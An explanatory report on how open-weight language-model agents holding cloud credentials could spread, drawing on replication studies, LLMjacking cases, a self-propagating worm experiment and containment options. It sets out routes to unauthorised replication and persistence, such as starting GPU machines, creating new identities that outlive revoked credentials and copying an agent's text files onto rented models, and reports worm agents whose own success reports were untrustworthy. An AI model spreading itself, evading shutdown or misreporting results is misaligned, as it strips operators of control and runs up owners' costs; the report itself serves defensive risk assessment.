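# Open-weight language models with cloud credentials: how an agent could spread and what containment would require

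## What does it mean to give an open-weight model system-level access?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. Many people and organisations run these models as agents, using software that carries out the commands a model writes and returns the results so it can write the next one. If they also connect the agent to a cloud account, its commands can start and stop rented computers, alter stored data and change who else has access. Safety researchers study this arrangement because an agent might start extra copies of itself or install itself on machines without authorisation, and the developer of a published model has no way to turn those copies off.

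Some people use "system-level access" to mean full control of one computer, and others use it to mean control of a whole cloud account, which may include hundreds of computers. An agent can fully control a computer without having any control over the account that rents it.

### Weights, model server, harness

In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of its flagship model on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models for download (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The weights are a set of very large files. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights) and gives instructions for running the model with vLLM, a widely used model server.

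A model's files do nothing until a model server loads them into the memory of graphics processors (GPUs). The server then receives requests containing text, and for some models images, and answers each with text. It has no means of its own to open a spreadsheet or contact a cloud provider, however capable the model is.

The harness, an ordinary program, adds those means. It sends the model server the operator's instructions and a description of the available tools, then reads the reply. If the reply contains a tool request in the agreed format, the harness carries it out, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back for another reply. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool request or the harness stops it. An "agent" is this whole system running together.

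Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, built its 2026 experiments around the same three parts. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a full copy of an agent needs the weights, the software that serves them and the harness. The weights take up the most space, about 119 gigabytes for the largest model whose weights the researchers used. The harnesses for the open-weight models were open-source coding tools that anyone can install. Such tools can require a person's approval before running a command, but the researchers turned that step off so the agent could work alone.

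### One request, followed through

Suppose an operator types "resize this database". The harness passes this instruction to the model server with a list of available tools, one of which can send requests to the cloud provider. The model replies with a short piece of structured text that names an operation, a database and a new size, but nothing in the account has changed yet.

The harness turns that text into a request to the provider's programming interface and attaches proof of a credential, a key or token that identifies the caller. The provider's software checks whether the credential is genuine and which identity it belongs to, then whether that identity is allowed to perform this operation on this database. If both checks succeed, the provider makes the change and sends back a response, which the harness passes to the model. The model may check the database's status a few times before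 it writes "done" to the operator.

Small details in such a request can matter a lot. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud provider, changing a database's computing power and memory causes an outage. The change waits for the next maintenance window unless the request includes an instruction to apply it immediately. The model writes the whole request, so an agent could pick the right size and still take a shop's website down at noon by including that instruction. AWS's *Modifying an Amazon RDS DB instance* advises human administrators to try any change on a test database first.

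The credential for the operator's account is stored in the harness or on the machine that runs it, not in the model's weights, so the same model can be harmless in one setting and powerful in another. The cloud provider checks only identity and permission, so it cannot detect requests that are mistaken or that the operator never intended.

### What a cloud account contains

AWS describes an account as a container for everything a customer creates and as the basic security boundary around it. An account can contain virtual machines (rented computers that share physical hardware with others), storage, databases and the networks that connect them. Each machine that anyone starts in the account adds to the owner's bill, and AWS offers quotas that limit how much an account can start.

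The account also contains identities. An identity may be a user, which is typically a person, or a role, which is a set of permissions that a person, program or machine can take on temporarily. Credentials prove which identity is acting, and policies attached to that identity list what it may do. A new user has no permissions, according to AWS's *Walkthroughs that use policies to manage access to your Amazon S3 resources*, and one account has no access to another until somebody explicitly allows it. An identity has broad access only if a person, or a tool acting for a person, has added it.

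Every AWS account begins with one identity, the "root user", which has complete access to everything in the account, including billing. AWS strongly advises customers not to use it for everyday work. "Root" is also the traditional name for the user with full control of a single Linux computer. When Air and colleagues say that an agent "got root" on a target, they mean that it gained full control of that one machine. Root access to a machine gives the agent no authority over the cloud account that contains it.

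Root access to a cloud machine can indirectly bring cloud permissions. Operators often attach a role to a virtual machine so that its programs can reach storage or databases without a person signing in, and AWS lists several standard roles for this purpose. Whoever controls the machine can generally use its role, so the permissions gained through root depend on that role and can range from none to control of the entire account.

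### Three grants compared

Three grants that an operator might plausibly make show how far apart the meanings of "access" lie.

| Grant | What the agent can read | What it can change | What this grant alone does not allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access to one storage folder | The files in that folder | Nothing in the account | Adding files, opening other folders, starting machines |
| Full control of one virtual machine | Everything on that machine | Its programs, files, users and settings | Starting other machines, changing the account's identities |
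| Administrator rights over the account | Nearly everything in the account | Machines, storage, databases, networks, and the permissions of other identities | Entering other accounts that have not allowed it |

The folder grant is as narrow as it looks if the operator writes it properly. AWS's *Controlling access to a bucket with user policies* explains that a storage "bucket" holds a flat list of objects, and the folders on the screen are a way of grouping them. A grant for one folder is therefore a rule about a group of objects in the bucket. An operator can allow listing and downloading but not uploading, because each needs a separate permission, according to AWS's instructions for confining a user to one folder. Read-only access is riskier when its scope is wide. AWS's ready-made read-only policy for a whole account doesn't allow changes, but it lets its holder read the data in storage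 buckets and some database tables, which could include customer records or a password left in a file.

An agent with full control of a virtual machine can install software, delete files and keep programs running in the background. If the machine has suitable GPUs and enough disk space, the agent can also run a model server. What else it can reach depends on the network's rules, the machine's role and any credentials stored on its disk, so "root on one machine" may give an agent very different access from one operator to another.

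Administrator rights remove most of these distinctions. AWS's AdministratorAccess policy covers every action on every service and resource in the account, and its holder can pass permissions on to others. The billing console is a partial exception, since access to it has to be activated separately. PowerUserAccess, the policy that AWS offers to developers, also covers nearly every service, so its holder can start machines and delete databases, but it withholds most control over identities. That difference is probably the most important one in the permission system for anyone trying to remove an agent from an account, because an administrator can create a new user with new credentials, and that user still exists after somebody cancels the credential that created it.

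### The hardware that capable models need

Permissions determine what an agent may do, but its model can run only where the GPUs have enough memory to hold the weights, with some room to spare. A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 54 gigabytes and fits on one data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. In May 2026 Palisade ran a model of that size, Qwen3.6-27B from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a single Nvidia A100, and Air and colleagues put the rental cost at $1 to $2 an hour. Renting it continuously would cost roughly $700 to $1,500 a month. They also ran a 122-billion-parameter model from the same family on two of Nvidia's faster H100s, for $5 to $8 an hour.

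Later prices agree with the higher figure. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported hourly prices per GPU of $2.74 for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones, so two GPUs cost about $5.50 to $7 an hour. Air and colleagues add that, by a size threshold that the research group Epoch AI uses, the 27-billion-parameter model is small enough for the best consumer graphics cards.

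The strongest open-weight models are far bigger. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, whose weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, some thirteen times as much as those of Palisade's 122-billion-parameter model. AMD ran K3 on eight of its MI355X GPUs. Nvidia's B300 has the same amount of memory per chip, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) estimates that renting one cost $10.85 an hour in late November. At that price, eight would cost about $87 an hour, or a little over $2,000 a day. That would be enough to run the model, but not to serve heavy demand. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for production use, according to Northflank, which sells hosting for such models.

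The money buys a good deal of ability. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on realistic work through a computer's command line, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, scored 66.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2%. This one benchmark somewhat understates the gap between open-weight and closed models. Across many tests, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months in 2026, Epoch AI calculates. Still, some open-weight models now rival the leading companies' products, though for now these are not the models that run on one cheap GPU.

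An operator also does not need to own or rent GPUs. The harness can run on a small, cheap machine and send requests to a model server that someone else maintains, as with Moonshot's paid service. Such an agent can hold powerful cloud credentials while its weights are in another company's data centre.

### Why operators grant broad access

An agent can end up with wide permissions without anyone being reckless, because the work tends to require them. AWS sells a "DevOps Agent" that investigates failures in customers' systems. According to AWS, it uses monitoring tools, code repositories and deployment records to find the root cause, then writes a repair plan that includes how to check that the repair worked and how to undo it. An outage might come from a code change, a full disk or a broken dependency in another system, so an agent that can see only one of these will often miss the cause.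 AWS says the agent can also hold roles in several accounts at once, because customers' systems often span several. AWS runs this service itself, but an operator could give the same work to an open-weight model, which would need much the same access.

An agent usually gets read access first and permission to make changes later. In June 2026 AWS published *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, a ready-made set of elevated permissions that lets its DevOps agent alter a customer's resources once an operator has approved the action. Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, an August trial by a Japanese cloud consultancy, quotes AWS's explanation that the broad role is only a "ceiling". For each approved action, the agent receives credentials that cover only that operation and those resources, and AWS keeps a list of the actions that can ever qualify. These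 safeguards are carefully designed, but they are part of AWS's product, so somebody who connects a downloaded model to a general-purpose harness would have to build their own.

Restricting an agent's permissions takes effort, which is another, and perhaps stronger, reason for granting broad access. AWS recommends least privilege, the rule that an identity gets only the permissions its task needs, but says in the same guidance that writing such policies "takes time and expertise". Its ready-made policies are quicker to use but grant more access than necessary. AWS says customers can start with one of these, monitor which permissions are used, and then write a narrower policy. Until they do, the agent has more access than its job requires. Default settings can also grant broad access. According to the setup instructions for one AWS migration tool, the deployment software creates a role with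 AdministratorAccess unless the customer chooses otherwise, and AWS recommends reducing that role's permissions.

Long tasks also give operators a reason to grant broad access. Moonshot describes an internal test in which K3.1 Pro built and refined a simulation of human walking over 167 separate missions. Approving every step of a job like that is tedious, and an agent that lacks one permission can sit idle overnight. An operator in a hurry can avoid both problems by granting every permission in advance. The documentation shows how easily this happens, but not how many agents hold administrator credentials.

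### Could it, and would it?

In this report, an agent expands when it starts more machines or agent instances inside an account it can already use. It replicates when it sets up a working copy of itself on another machine, with a model to run it. Either counts as spread when it goes beyond what the operator authorised, so an agent that starts fifty more servers at its operator's request is not spreading.

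An agent's ability to spread depends on its skill, its credentials and the hardware it can reach. Air and colleagues distinguish this capability from propensity, which is whether the agent would copy itself without being told to. Their experiments measure only capability, because the prompt told the agent to replicate, so a model that scores high might never try it unprompted. Even then, a person could deliberately tell the model to replicate, and with published weights that person could be anyone who can pay for the GPUs.

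## What would an agent need in order to spread, and how much of it do administrator credentials supply?

Researchers listed the abilities that spread would take before any agent had them. METR, a non-profit then known as ARC Evals, proposed measuring "autonomous replication and adaptation" in July 2023, according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). The fullest early account comes from Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. An agent has the capability, on their definition, to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

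- make money, for instance by freelance work or cybercrime
- use money or other resources to get more computing power
- install its own weights and harness on new systems, and improve itself
- recognise that a strategy is failing and try another

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left stealing the weights off the list, because they wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk if somebody had already leaked or stolen them. An open-weight model's weights are already public, so the definition fits these models better than any others.

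The idea of an agent that can spread started as a threshold for assessing what agents could do. While an agent can't spread, its operator has a fair idea of the most it could do. Once it can, Kinniment and colleagues argue, people have to consider what it might achieve with "years of runtime and thousands or millions of copies", which is much harder to bound.

Their tests also showed that cloud credentials were of very little use to the agents, which were too incompetent to exploit them. Agents in 2023 often failed to open accounts with online services, even email, so the testers gave them working credentials for most tasks. Two of the twelve tasks came with an AWS account. One was to set up GPT-J, a small open model, on a rented server, and the other was to fine-tune a slightly larger one. None of the four agents finished either task. In the best attempt at the first, the agent rented a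 large machine and downloaded some relevant code, but got no further.

### Which barriers would hold?

In November 2024 METR published its "rogue replication threat model". Air and colleagues summarise it as treating autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Since then, people have mostly argued about which obstacles would stop such agents.

Money looks like a weak barrier to spreading. Plenty of legal and illegal work would cover the rent on the single GPU that a small model needs, though an agent would have to earn that money reliably. Access to the weights is no barrier for an open model. Identity checks are a stronger barrier, but they vary by seller, and an agent could pay a person to pass them.

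Sceptics put more weight on what happens after the first few copies. A population of rogue agents would operate at the edges of the economy while police, cloud providers and security firms tried to find it. The more work the agents did, the more visible they would become. They would also fall behind the leading companies' models, which run on vastly more hardware and would be helping the defenders. People who take the threat more seriously reply that agents could be very hard to remove completely even if they fell behind, much as some criminal networks are. The sceptics have a good case that early rogue agents wouldn't take over the world, but a company could still struggle to remove them from its systems.

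*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on METR's work, argues that copies that earn more or hide better would displace the others, so the population would come to be optimised for survival, and measures like monitoring model requests or shutting down servers would stop working. This requires copies that differ from one another and last long enough for the differences to matter. Copies with identical weights and instructions offer little variation for selection, at least until agents start rewriting their instructions or retraining themselves. Shutting down a server would also still stop whatever is running on it, though the difficulty is in finding every server.

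Meanwhile, the leading companies have given replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic first used it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then demoted it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from its thresholds for stricter safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

### Four requirements

*RepliBench*, the UK AI Security Institute's set of tests for replication abilities, adapts fault tree analysis, an engineering method that works backwards from a failure to the conditions that would produce it. It identifies four conditions for replication: obtaining resources, obtaining the weights, getting a copy running on new computers, and persisting there. A defender should be able to prevent replication by removing any one of these, provided the analysis hasn't missed another route. A model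 that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate in the wild, but one that passes each test separately might still fail to combine the tasks.

An administrator credential helps an agent most with getting resources. Without one, the agent has to find money and then a seller who will accept it as a customer. The institute found that models were already good at using cloud providers' interfaces and choosing machines of a suitable size, but failed its identity check completely. The owner of an existing account has already passed any such check and arranged payment, so the agent only has to do the part that models do well.

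The credential gives the agent use of the owner's credit rather than money, and only until somebody reads the bill or a limit takes effect. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists the limits that an organisation can set for itself: caps on resources, caps on the number of agents, and limits on cumulative spending. The cumulative limit matters because slow spending is easy to miss. One GPU at $2 an hour would hardly show in a large company's daily costs, yet it could keep an extra copy of a small model running all year. These limits are only effective if the agent's own credential can't raise them.

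An agent may not need the credential to get the weights. Administrator rights will generally give it access to the files if the operator runs the model server inside the account, but not if the model is on someone else's servers. With an open-weight model, the agent can download another copy. In a minority of Palisade's successful runs, the agent worked out that the weights were on Hugging Face and downloaded them from there instead of copying them from the first machine, although Air and colleagues had not suggested this. Protecting the local files would therefore achieve little by itself. Restricting egress, the traffic that leaves an environment, could block both the download and the transfer of a 119-gigabyte model to an outside machine. But an account administrator can normally rewrite the account's network rules, so this control works only if someone else has authority over them.

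To run on a new computer, an agent needs suitable GPUs, a model server, a harness and enough skill to make them work together. Palisade's agents had to break into another machine before they could install anything. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck for replication in the wild is probably finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable, because few machines on the internet have the right hardware. An administrator credential removes that bottleneck inside the account. The agent can start a machine of the right type and have full control of it immediately, without breaking in. Palisade's experiments therefore tested a much harder first step than the one facing an agent with cloud administrator rights.

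An operator can make it harder for an agent to spread by withholding permission to start GPU machines, or by setting the account's quota for them to zero. Most agents that manage databases or investigate outages never need such machines, so these limits wouldn't affect their ordinary work. The limits also wouldn't stop an agent from starting small machines that send requests to a model somewhere else.

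Persistence means keeping access to the new computers and staying out of human control for an extended period. Administrator rights help a good deal because they let the agent create new identities, but they don't hide what it creates. The new machines and users are still in the owner's account, where the owner can list them and the provider can bill for them. The most effective control is to withhold the power to manage identities from the agent, as AWS's PowerUserAccess policy largely does, and leave it with a person.

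Models were slow to get better at persistence. Kinniment and colleagues asked one agent to make its own harness restart automatically, and it wrote a command that would have killed the harness if the real one had been on that machine. Two years later, the institute still found that models struggled to set up lasting deployments from scratch. It also named identity checks and realistic defences around the weights as obstacles, but an open-weight agent with an administrator credential can skip both. The agent's remaining obstacles are persistence and any limits the operator has placed beyond its reach.

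### Do stolen credentials turn into compute?

Criminals already do part of this by stealing cloud credentials and using them to run AI models at the owner's expense, a crime that the security company Sysdig named "LLMjacking". Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) tracked attackers' requests over several months to Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that charges customers for each use of a hosted model. The attackers usually made hundreds of requests a day, but on 11 July 2024 they made about 61,000 in three hours, out of roughly 85,000 that Sysdig counted over the whole period.

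Sysdig had earlier calculated that a thief could run up more than $46,000 a day using Anthropic's Claude 2 models, and it raised the figure to over $100,000 for the newer Claude 3 Opus. These are estimates of possible losses rather than typical ones, but they don't look inflated. MSSP Alert, a trade publication for security firms, describes an attack that left the victim owing $30,000 after three hours, a faster rate than Sysdig's higher estimate. At November 2026 prices, $100,000 would rent nearly fifty machines for a day, each with the eight large GPUs that Kimi K3 needs.

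Sysdig saw the thieves enable models that the account owner had left off, and it warns customers not to treat that setting as a security measure. An operator who gives an agent administrator rights cannot rely on such settings either, because the agent can change any setting that those rights cover.

Around 95% of the prompts that Sysdig collected were for role-playing conversations, many of them sexual. Some attackers sold access to people whom the AI companies had banned or who lived in countries under sanctions. By August 2026, the Indian newspaper Business Standard was describing access to AI models as something thieves could sell even if they didn't care about the victim's data. It cited a report by the security company CrowdStrike in which model access made up 16% of the observed techniques from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

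So a stolen credential can be turned into AI output quickly and at a scale that hurts the owner. But in these cases people stole the credentials and used them to query models that the cloud provider was already running, so they didn't have to load weights onto GPUs or keep a server running. The thefts are therefore better evidence about agents that call a hosted model than about agents that run their own copy.

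### Four kinds of spread, and what closing the account would end

An agent with administrator rights could spread in four different ways. The last column of this table covers the case where the provider stops every machine in the original account and cancels every credential the account issued.

| Kind of spread | What administrator rights supply | What they do not supply | Does closing the account end it? |
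|---|---|---|---|
| More machines or agents inside the account | Almost everything, up to the quotas | Money of the agent's own, or a way to keep costs off the bill | Yes |
| Reach into connected accounts | Use of any access that the other account already allows | Entry to accounts that have not allowed it | It closes the route, but anything already set up in the other account can continue |
| A full copy on outside machines | A place to prepare the copy and send it from | The outside machine and the right to use it | No |
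| A copy of the agent's text files, using a rented model | A cheap machine, and perhaps paid access to a model | Once outside, a host and a way to pay for the model | Only if the copy still depends on the account for its machine or its model |

Expansion inside the account is the easiest kind for the agent to achieve and also the easiest to end, because closing the account would stop the extra agents. But the account probably also holds the operator's business, so closing it would take down the website and the customer database too. An operator is therefore likely to try removing the agent's machines and users one at a time first, and may miss some. If the agent has its own account with nothing else of value in it, the operator can close that account without disrupting the business.

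Whether an agent can spread between connected accounts depends on the access people have already granted. Companies often let one central account manage many others, and an agent with administrator credentials for the central account could use those permissions to reach the others without breaking in. The owners of the other accounts can refuse or narrow this access. If they haven't, cleaning up means inspecting every account that trusted the central one.

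Most research on replication is about full copies on outside machines, where the credential helps least. The agent has to buy, borrow or break into somebody else's computer. If it succeeds, closing the first account won't stop the copy. Air and colleagues point out that the copy holds the full weights and runs them locally, so it has no outside dependencies once the transfer is complete.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) counts replication among the properties that matter for loss of control because it lets an agent move beyond its developer's infrastructure. An open-weight model is already outside that infrastructure when someone starts it, so the relevant boundary is the operator's account. Beyond that account, it is unclear who is in charge. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that no party has the authority to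 enforce a shutdown across all the systems involved, and places the problem at the limit of what a deploying organisation can handle.

A newer worry is that an agent could spread by copying only its text files. OpenClaw, an open-source harness that became very popular in early 2026, keeps what is distinctive about each agent in a few files of instructions, personality and notes. These total tens of kilobytes, less than a millionth of the size of the weights that Palisade's agents moved. Anybody can download the harness, and a model provider runs the model, so the agent needs only a small server and a working key for some model to copy itself. People who discuss this possibility call such agents "personality self-replicators" and expect them to appear sooner than agents that carry weights, because the copying takes so little skill.

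These copies are also weaker, because each one depends on a hosting company and a model provider, and either can cut it off. Monitoring model requests therefore remains useful against them, whether or not it works against agents that run their own weights. People usually compare such copies to computer viruses, which cost a lot of money and effort without threatening civilisation. Open-weight models make the copies harder to cut off, since several companies may sell access to the same model and a copy that one of them refuses can try the next. A copy could also use a stolen key to access its model, as the LLMjackers did. If the key came from the original account, closing that account would stop the copy until it found another key.

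### A person's decision or the agent's own

A person could start any of the four kinds of spread by telling the agent to do it. That person can pay for the first machines, pass the identity checks and choose a model that complies. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a weak obstacle because, as Air and colleagues note, further training can remove the refusals from an open-weight model. The remaining obstacles are the shortage of suitable machines outside the person's own accounts, the chance that defenders notice, and the risk of arrest.

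*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario, describes about 100,000 rogue agents by November 2026, after the release of a capable open model. That number is invented, and the scenario is more useful for its assumptions that most of the agents start with money and instructions from people and that 70% exist to earn income. Agents with starting funds would have an advantage over agents that had to earn the money to pay for their first month of server rental.

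An agent that hasn't been told to spread faces more barriers, because it must start trying to do so on its own and without its operator intervening. Air and colleagues add that a closed model would have to extract or recreate its weights, and that the most capable models may need specialised hardware. Public weights remove the first of these problems, and smaller models ease the second. Motive remains a barrier. Air and colleagues cite the AI Security Institute's report that it saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations. They also warn that companies are training agents for increasingly long tasks, and an agent with a long task does better if it keeps running and controls more resources.

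An agent might spread without any drive to survive. If an operator tells it to keep a service available at all times, it might start spare machines, or a second instance of itself as a backup, because that seems like a sensible way to do the job. Starting them without the operator's authorisation would already be spread, and an administrator credential would allow every request involved.

The closest look at agents with broad inside access is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones,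 but not the means to make them highly robust. METR acknowledges a weakness in the exercise, which is that the companies took part voluntarily and could withdraw without public notice.

METR's conclusion fits the institute's earlier finding that models were better at obtaining machines than at keeping them. That may soon change, because METR's assessment ended in mid-March and it expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, as Epoch AI calculates, the strongest open-weight models have probably now reached the level that METR examined.

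## What have models managed in replication tests?

In 2023, the best agent that Kinniment and colleagues tested rented a server but never got a small model running on it. In March 2025, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that 11 of the 32 open-weight models they tested made at least one complete working copy of themselves. Researchers have since added steps that the Fudan team left out, such as having the model break into another machine before copying itself there, or having the copy make another copy.

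### Copying onto a machine the agent may use

Pan and colleagues ran each agent in a container, an isolated environment that works much like a separate computer, and told it to copy itself into a second container on the same physical server. They gave it the key to a login service, modelled on Google Cloud's, that would start the second container and let the agent in. The second container had its own data-centre GPU. The agent's files included scripts for starting the model server, but the researchers had left some necessary software off the installation list, so the agent had to work out what was missing.

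Each model had ten trials, with a limit of two hours for models above 30 billion parameters and 40 minutes for smaller ones. A trial succeeded if the model server and the harness were running in the second container and the new agent answered a greeting from the tester. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, with about 32 billion parameters, succeeded in seven trials, as did a model from the French company Mistral that is almost four times as large. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, small enough to run on a decent home computer, succeeded in three. With only ten trials per model, seven successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

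OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently reported that their own models could do only a few of the component tasks. Pan and colleagues complain that the companies published too little about their harnesses, and they think the evaluations understated what the models could do. That is plausible, because the models that succeeded at Fudan ranked well below the companies' models on public leaderboards. But the tasks also differed. For example, OpenAI's version of obtaining resources involved a Bitcoin wallet, while the Fudan agents only had to use a key they already held.

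That simplification makes the Fudan test unusually relevant to cloud credentials, since an account administrator can get a GPU machine in much the same way. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-32B in September 2024, so current open-weight models can very probably make a copy inside an account that lets them start suitable machines. The 70% rate wouldn't carry over exactly, because a real cloud account is more complicated than a simple login service and an operator may not have left start-up scripts next to the weights. But Pan and colleagues also saw some copies succeed when the second container had missing tools, a restricted network or too little disk space.

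In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the parts of replication separately. Its *RepliBench* tests, developed by Black, Stickland and colleagues, consist of 86 tasks in 20 families. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the families, according to Air and colleagues. A task counts as passed if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. This standard is generous, since an agent with only a 7% chance of success per attempt would pass about half the time. It is a sensible way to look for danger, because an agent may be able to try again, but a high score doesn't show that an agent can reliably complete each step.

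Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving quickly. One of the harder task families, "Recursive Replication", asked an agent to deploy copies of itself across a network and then checked whether a copy could do the same job. AISI found that models struggled with this kind of work, but Air and colleagues cite later AISI figures showing that measured replication capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. These figures are results from AISI's own evaluations, and the 60% is not the chance that an agent could spread across the internet.

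### Breaking in first

Palisade's agents started without access to the second machine. Air and colleagues installed a web application with one planted weakness on that machine and told the agent to break in, copy over the weights and harness, and start a model server. The agent had to find the weakness by itself and use it to obtain login details that the application stored. A run counted as successful if the copied model answered a request. This standard is slightly looser than Fudan's, which also required the copied harness to be running.

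The researchers made the task easier in several ways. The prompt named the target machine, which had a simple weakness, suitable GPUs and no defensive software. For the open-weight models, one agent broke in and another did the copying, so that the second could start with an empty conversation instead of one full of details about the break-in.

Excluding runs in which the model refused, Qwen3.5-122B made a working copy in 9 of 47 runs (19%). The newer and much smaller Qwen3.6-27B did so in 16 of 48 (33%). How recently Alibaba had trained the model evidently mattered more than its size. Comparing two other Alibaba models with the same number of parameters makes this clearer. Qwen3.5-35B gained full control of the target in 9 of 25 runs but never produced a copy, while its successor, Qwen3.6-35B, gained full control in 25 of 31 and produced four copies.

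Closed models improved even faster. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs (6%), and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 29 of 36 (81%). OpenAI's GPT-5 failed in all 47 of its runs, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36 (33%). These models' weights were on their developers' servers, so they could not copy themselves and copied Qwen3.5-122B instead. The results therefore show how well a stronger model can install a weaker one, and Air and colleagues use them to estimate what open-weight models will be able to do once they catch up.

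Casanova-Mazet, an outside commentator quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, called this "trajectory" the part that was really new. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it copied the weights across in only eight and got a working model in two. Opus 4.6 was much better at moving a very large set of files and getting complicated software to run, though no better at breaking in. Moving files and running software are ordinary system administration, which companies train their models to do because customers want it, so this part of replication is likely to keep improving whether or not anybody intends it to.

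An account administrator already has full control of any machine it starts, so the most useful figure for cloud accounts is the success rate once an agent has full control. Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy in 16 of the 28 runs in which it had gained full control (57%), Qwen3.5-122B in 9 of 30 (30%), and Opus 4.6 in 29 of 35 (83%). These rates are higher than the headline ones, and a better harness would probably raise them further. Air and colleagues say that most failures after the second agent started came from file transfers that timed out or conversations that grew too long for the model, and that they hadn't tuned their harnesses to avoid either problem.

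### Copies that make copies

A copy poses a limited problem if it can't make further copies, so Air and colleagues tested whether copies could. They saved successful copies exactly as the agent had left them, restarted them and set them to attack a new machine with a different weakness. Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell from 19% on the first machine to 9% on the second (10 of 114 runs) and 6% on the third (6 of 94). The samples are small enough that the drop from 9% to 6% could easily be due to chance.

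The copies gained full control of the second and third machines in about 95% of runs, compared with 64% for the first, so they had not become worse at breaking in. They failed more often at the later steps of finding the weights, transferring them and starting the server. This may be because each copy had to work with the installation the previous agent had left behind, but the machines also had different weaknesses, so the cause is unclear from these results.

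At these three rates, an agent with only one attempt at each machine would have roughly a 1 in 900 chance of getting through all three. But a spreading agent could try many machines. At a 9% success rate, a copy would need about 11 suitable targets to produce one successor on average, provided nobody removed it first. The test always supplied the next target, but on the internet the copy would have to find all 11 itself.

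The researchers also ran a chain without restarting anything between machines. They rented four GPU machines from three providers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and put a different weakness on each of the last three. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first machine and then left it alone. The agent broke into the second machine, installed a copy of itself and passed on the prompt, and the copies did the same until the model was running on all four. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was still working and could have gone on.

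Air and colleagues describe only one such chain, which shows that it can happen but not how often it would. Even if the model succeeded a third of the time at every machine, as it did on the first target in the main experiment, it would complete three steps in a row only about once in 27 attempts. Each machine's settings also pointed the same target name to the next machine in the chain, which made the task easier because the prompt would work unchanged every time.

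### Seven days on a company-like network

A chain with a single target at each step can't show how a group of copies would behave. In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues at the University of Toronto and other institutions published *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, which describes a test on a whole network. They built 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and internet-connected devices, then released one agent into the network and let it run for seven days without human help. They ran the experiment 15 times.

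The agent was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. The researchers did not retrain the model. They focused on the harness, the software around it, which recorded what the agent had learned, gave it reference material when it got stuck and let copies share their findings. The researchers planted at least one weakness in every machine, either a published software flaw or a more general mistake such as a default password, and the agent had to work out which weakness each machine had.

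On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and started running copies on 20.4 of them. A typical run produced about five generations of copies, and the maximum was seven. Because the agent could alter its own code, its reports of success couldn't be trusted. The researchers therefore inspected the machines directly and counted a success only when both the logs and the inspection supported it.

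The paper gives the first result as 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. 73.8% matches 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of weaknesses the agent correctly identified, so it is probably the share of identified weaknesses that the agent exploited. The paper's figure for machines with a running copy, 61.8%, is correct.

The worm reached this many machines even though only 44% of its attempts to gain administrator control succeeded. In two-thirds of the failures, the agent had chosen a suitable approach but written faulty code. When one copy failed, others tried the same machine later and sometimes took a different approach. The success rate of a single attempt can therefore be a poor guide to how far a group of agents will spread if nobody interferes. Trying again took time, though, and the worm needed about five days to reach half the network.

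Guan and colleagues helped the worm most with the copying step. The agent kept making mistakes when it tried to install its software on unfamiliar machines, so they wrote tools that did most of the installation. With those tools, it installed itself on 88% of the machines it had compromised. Palisade's agents had no such tools and failed at this stage in most of their runs, so the two sets of results are hard to compare.

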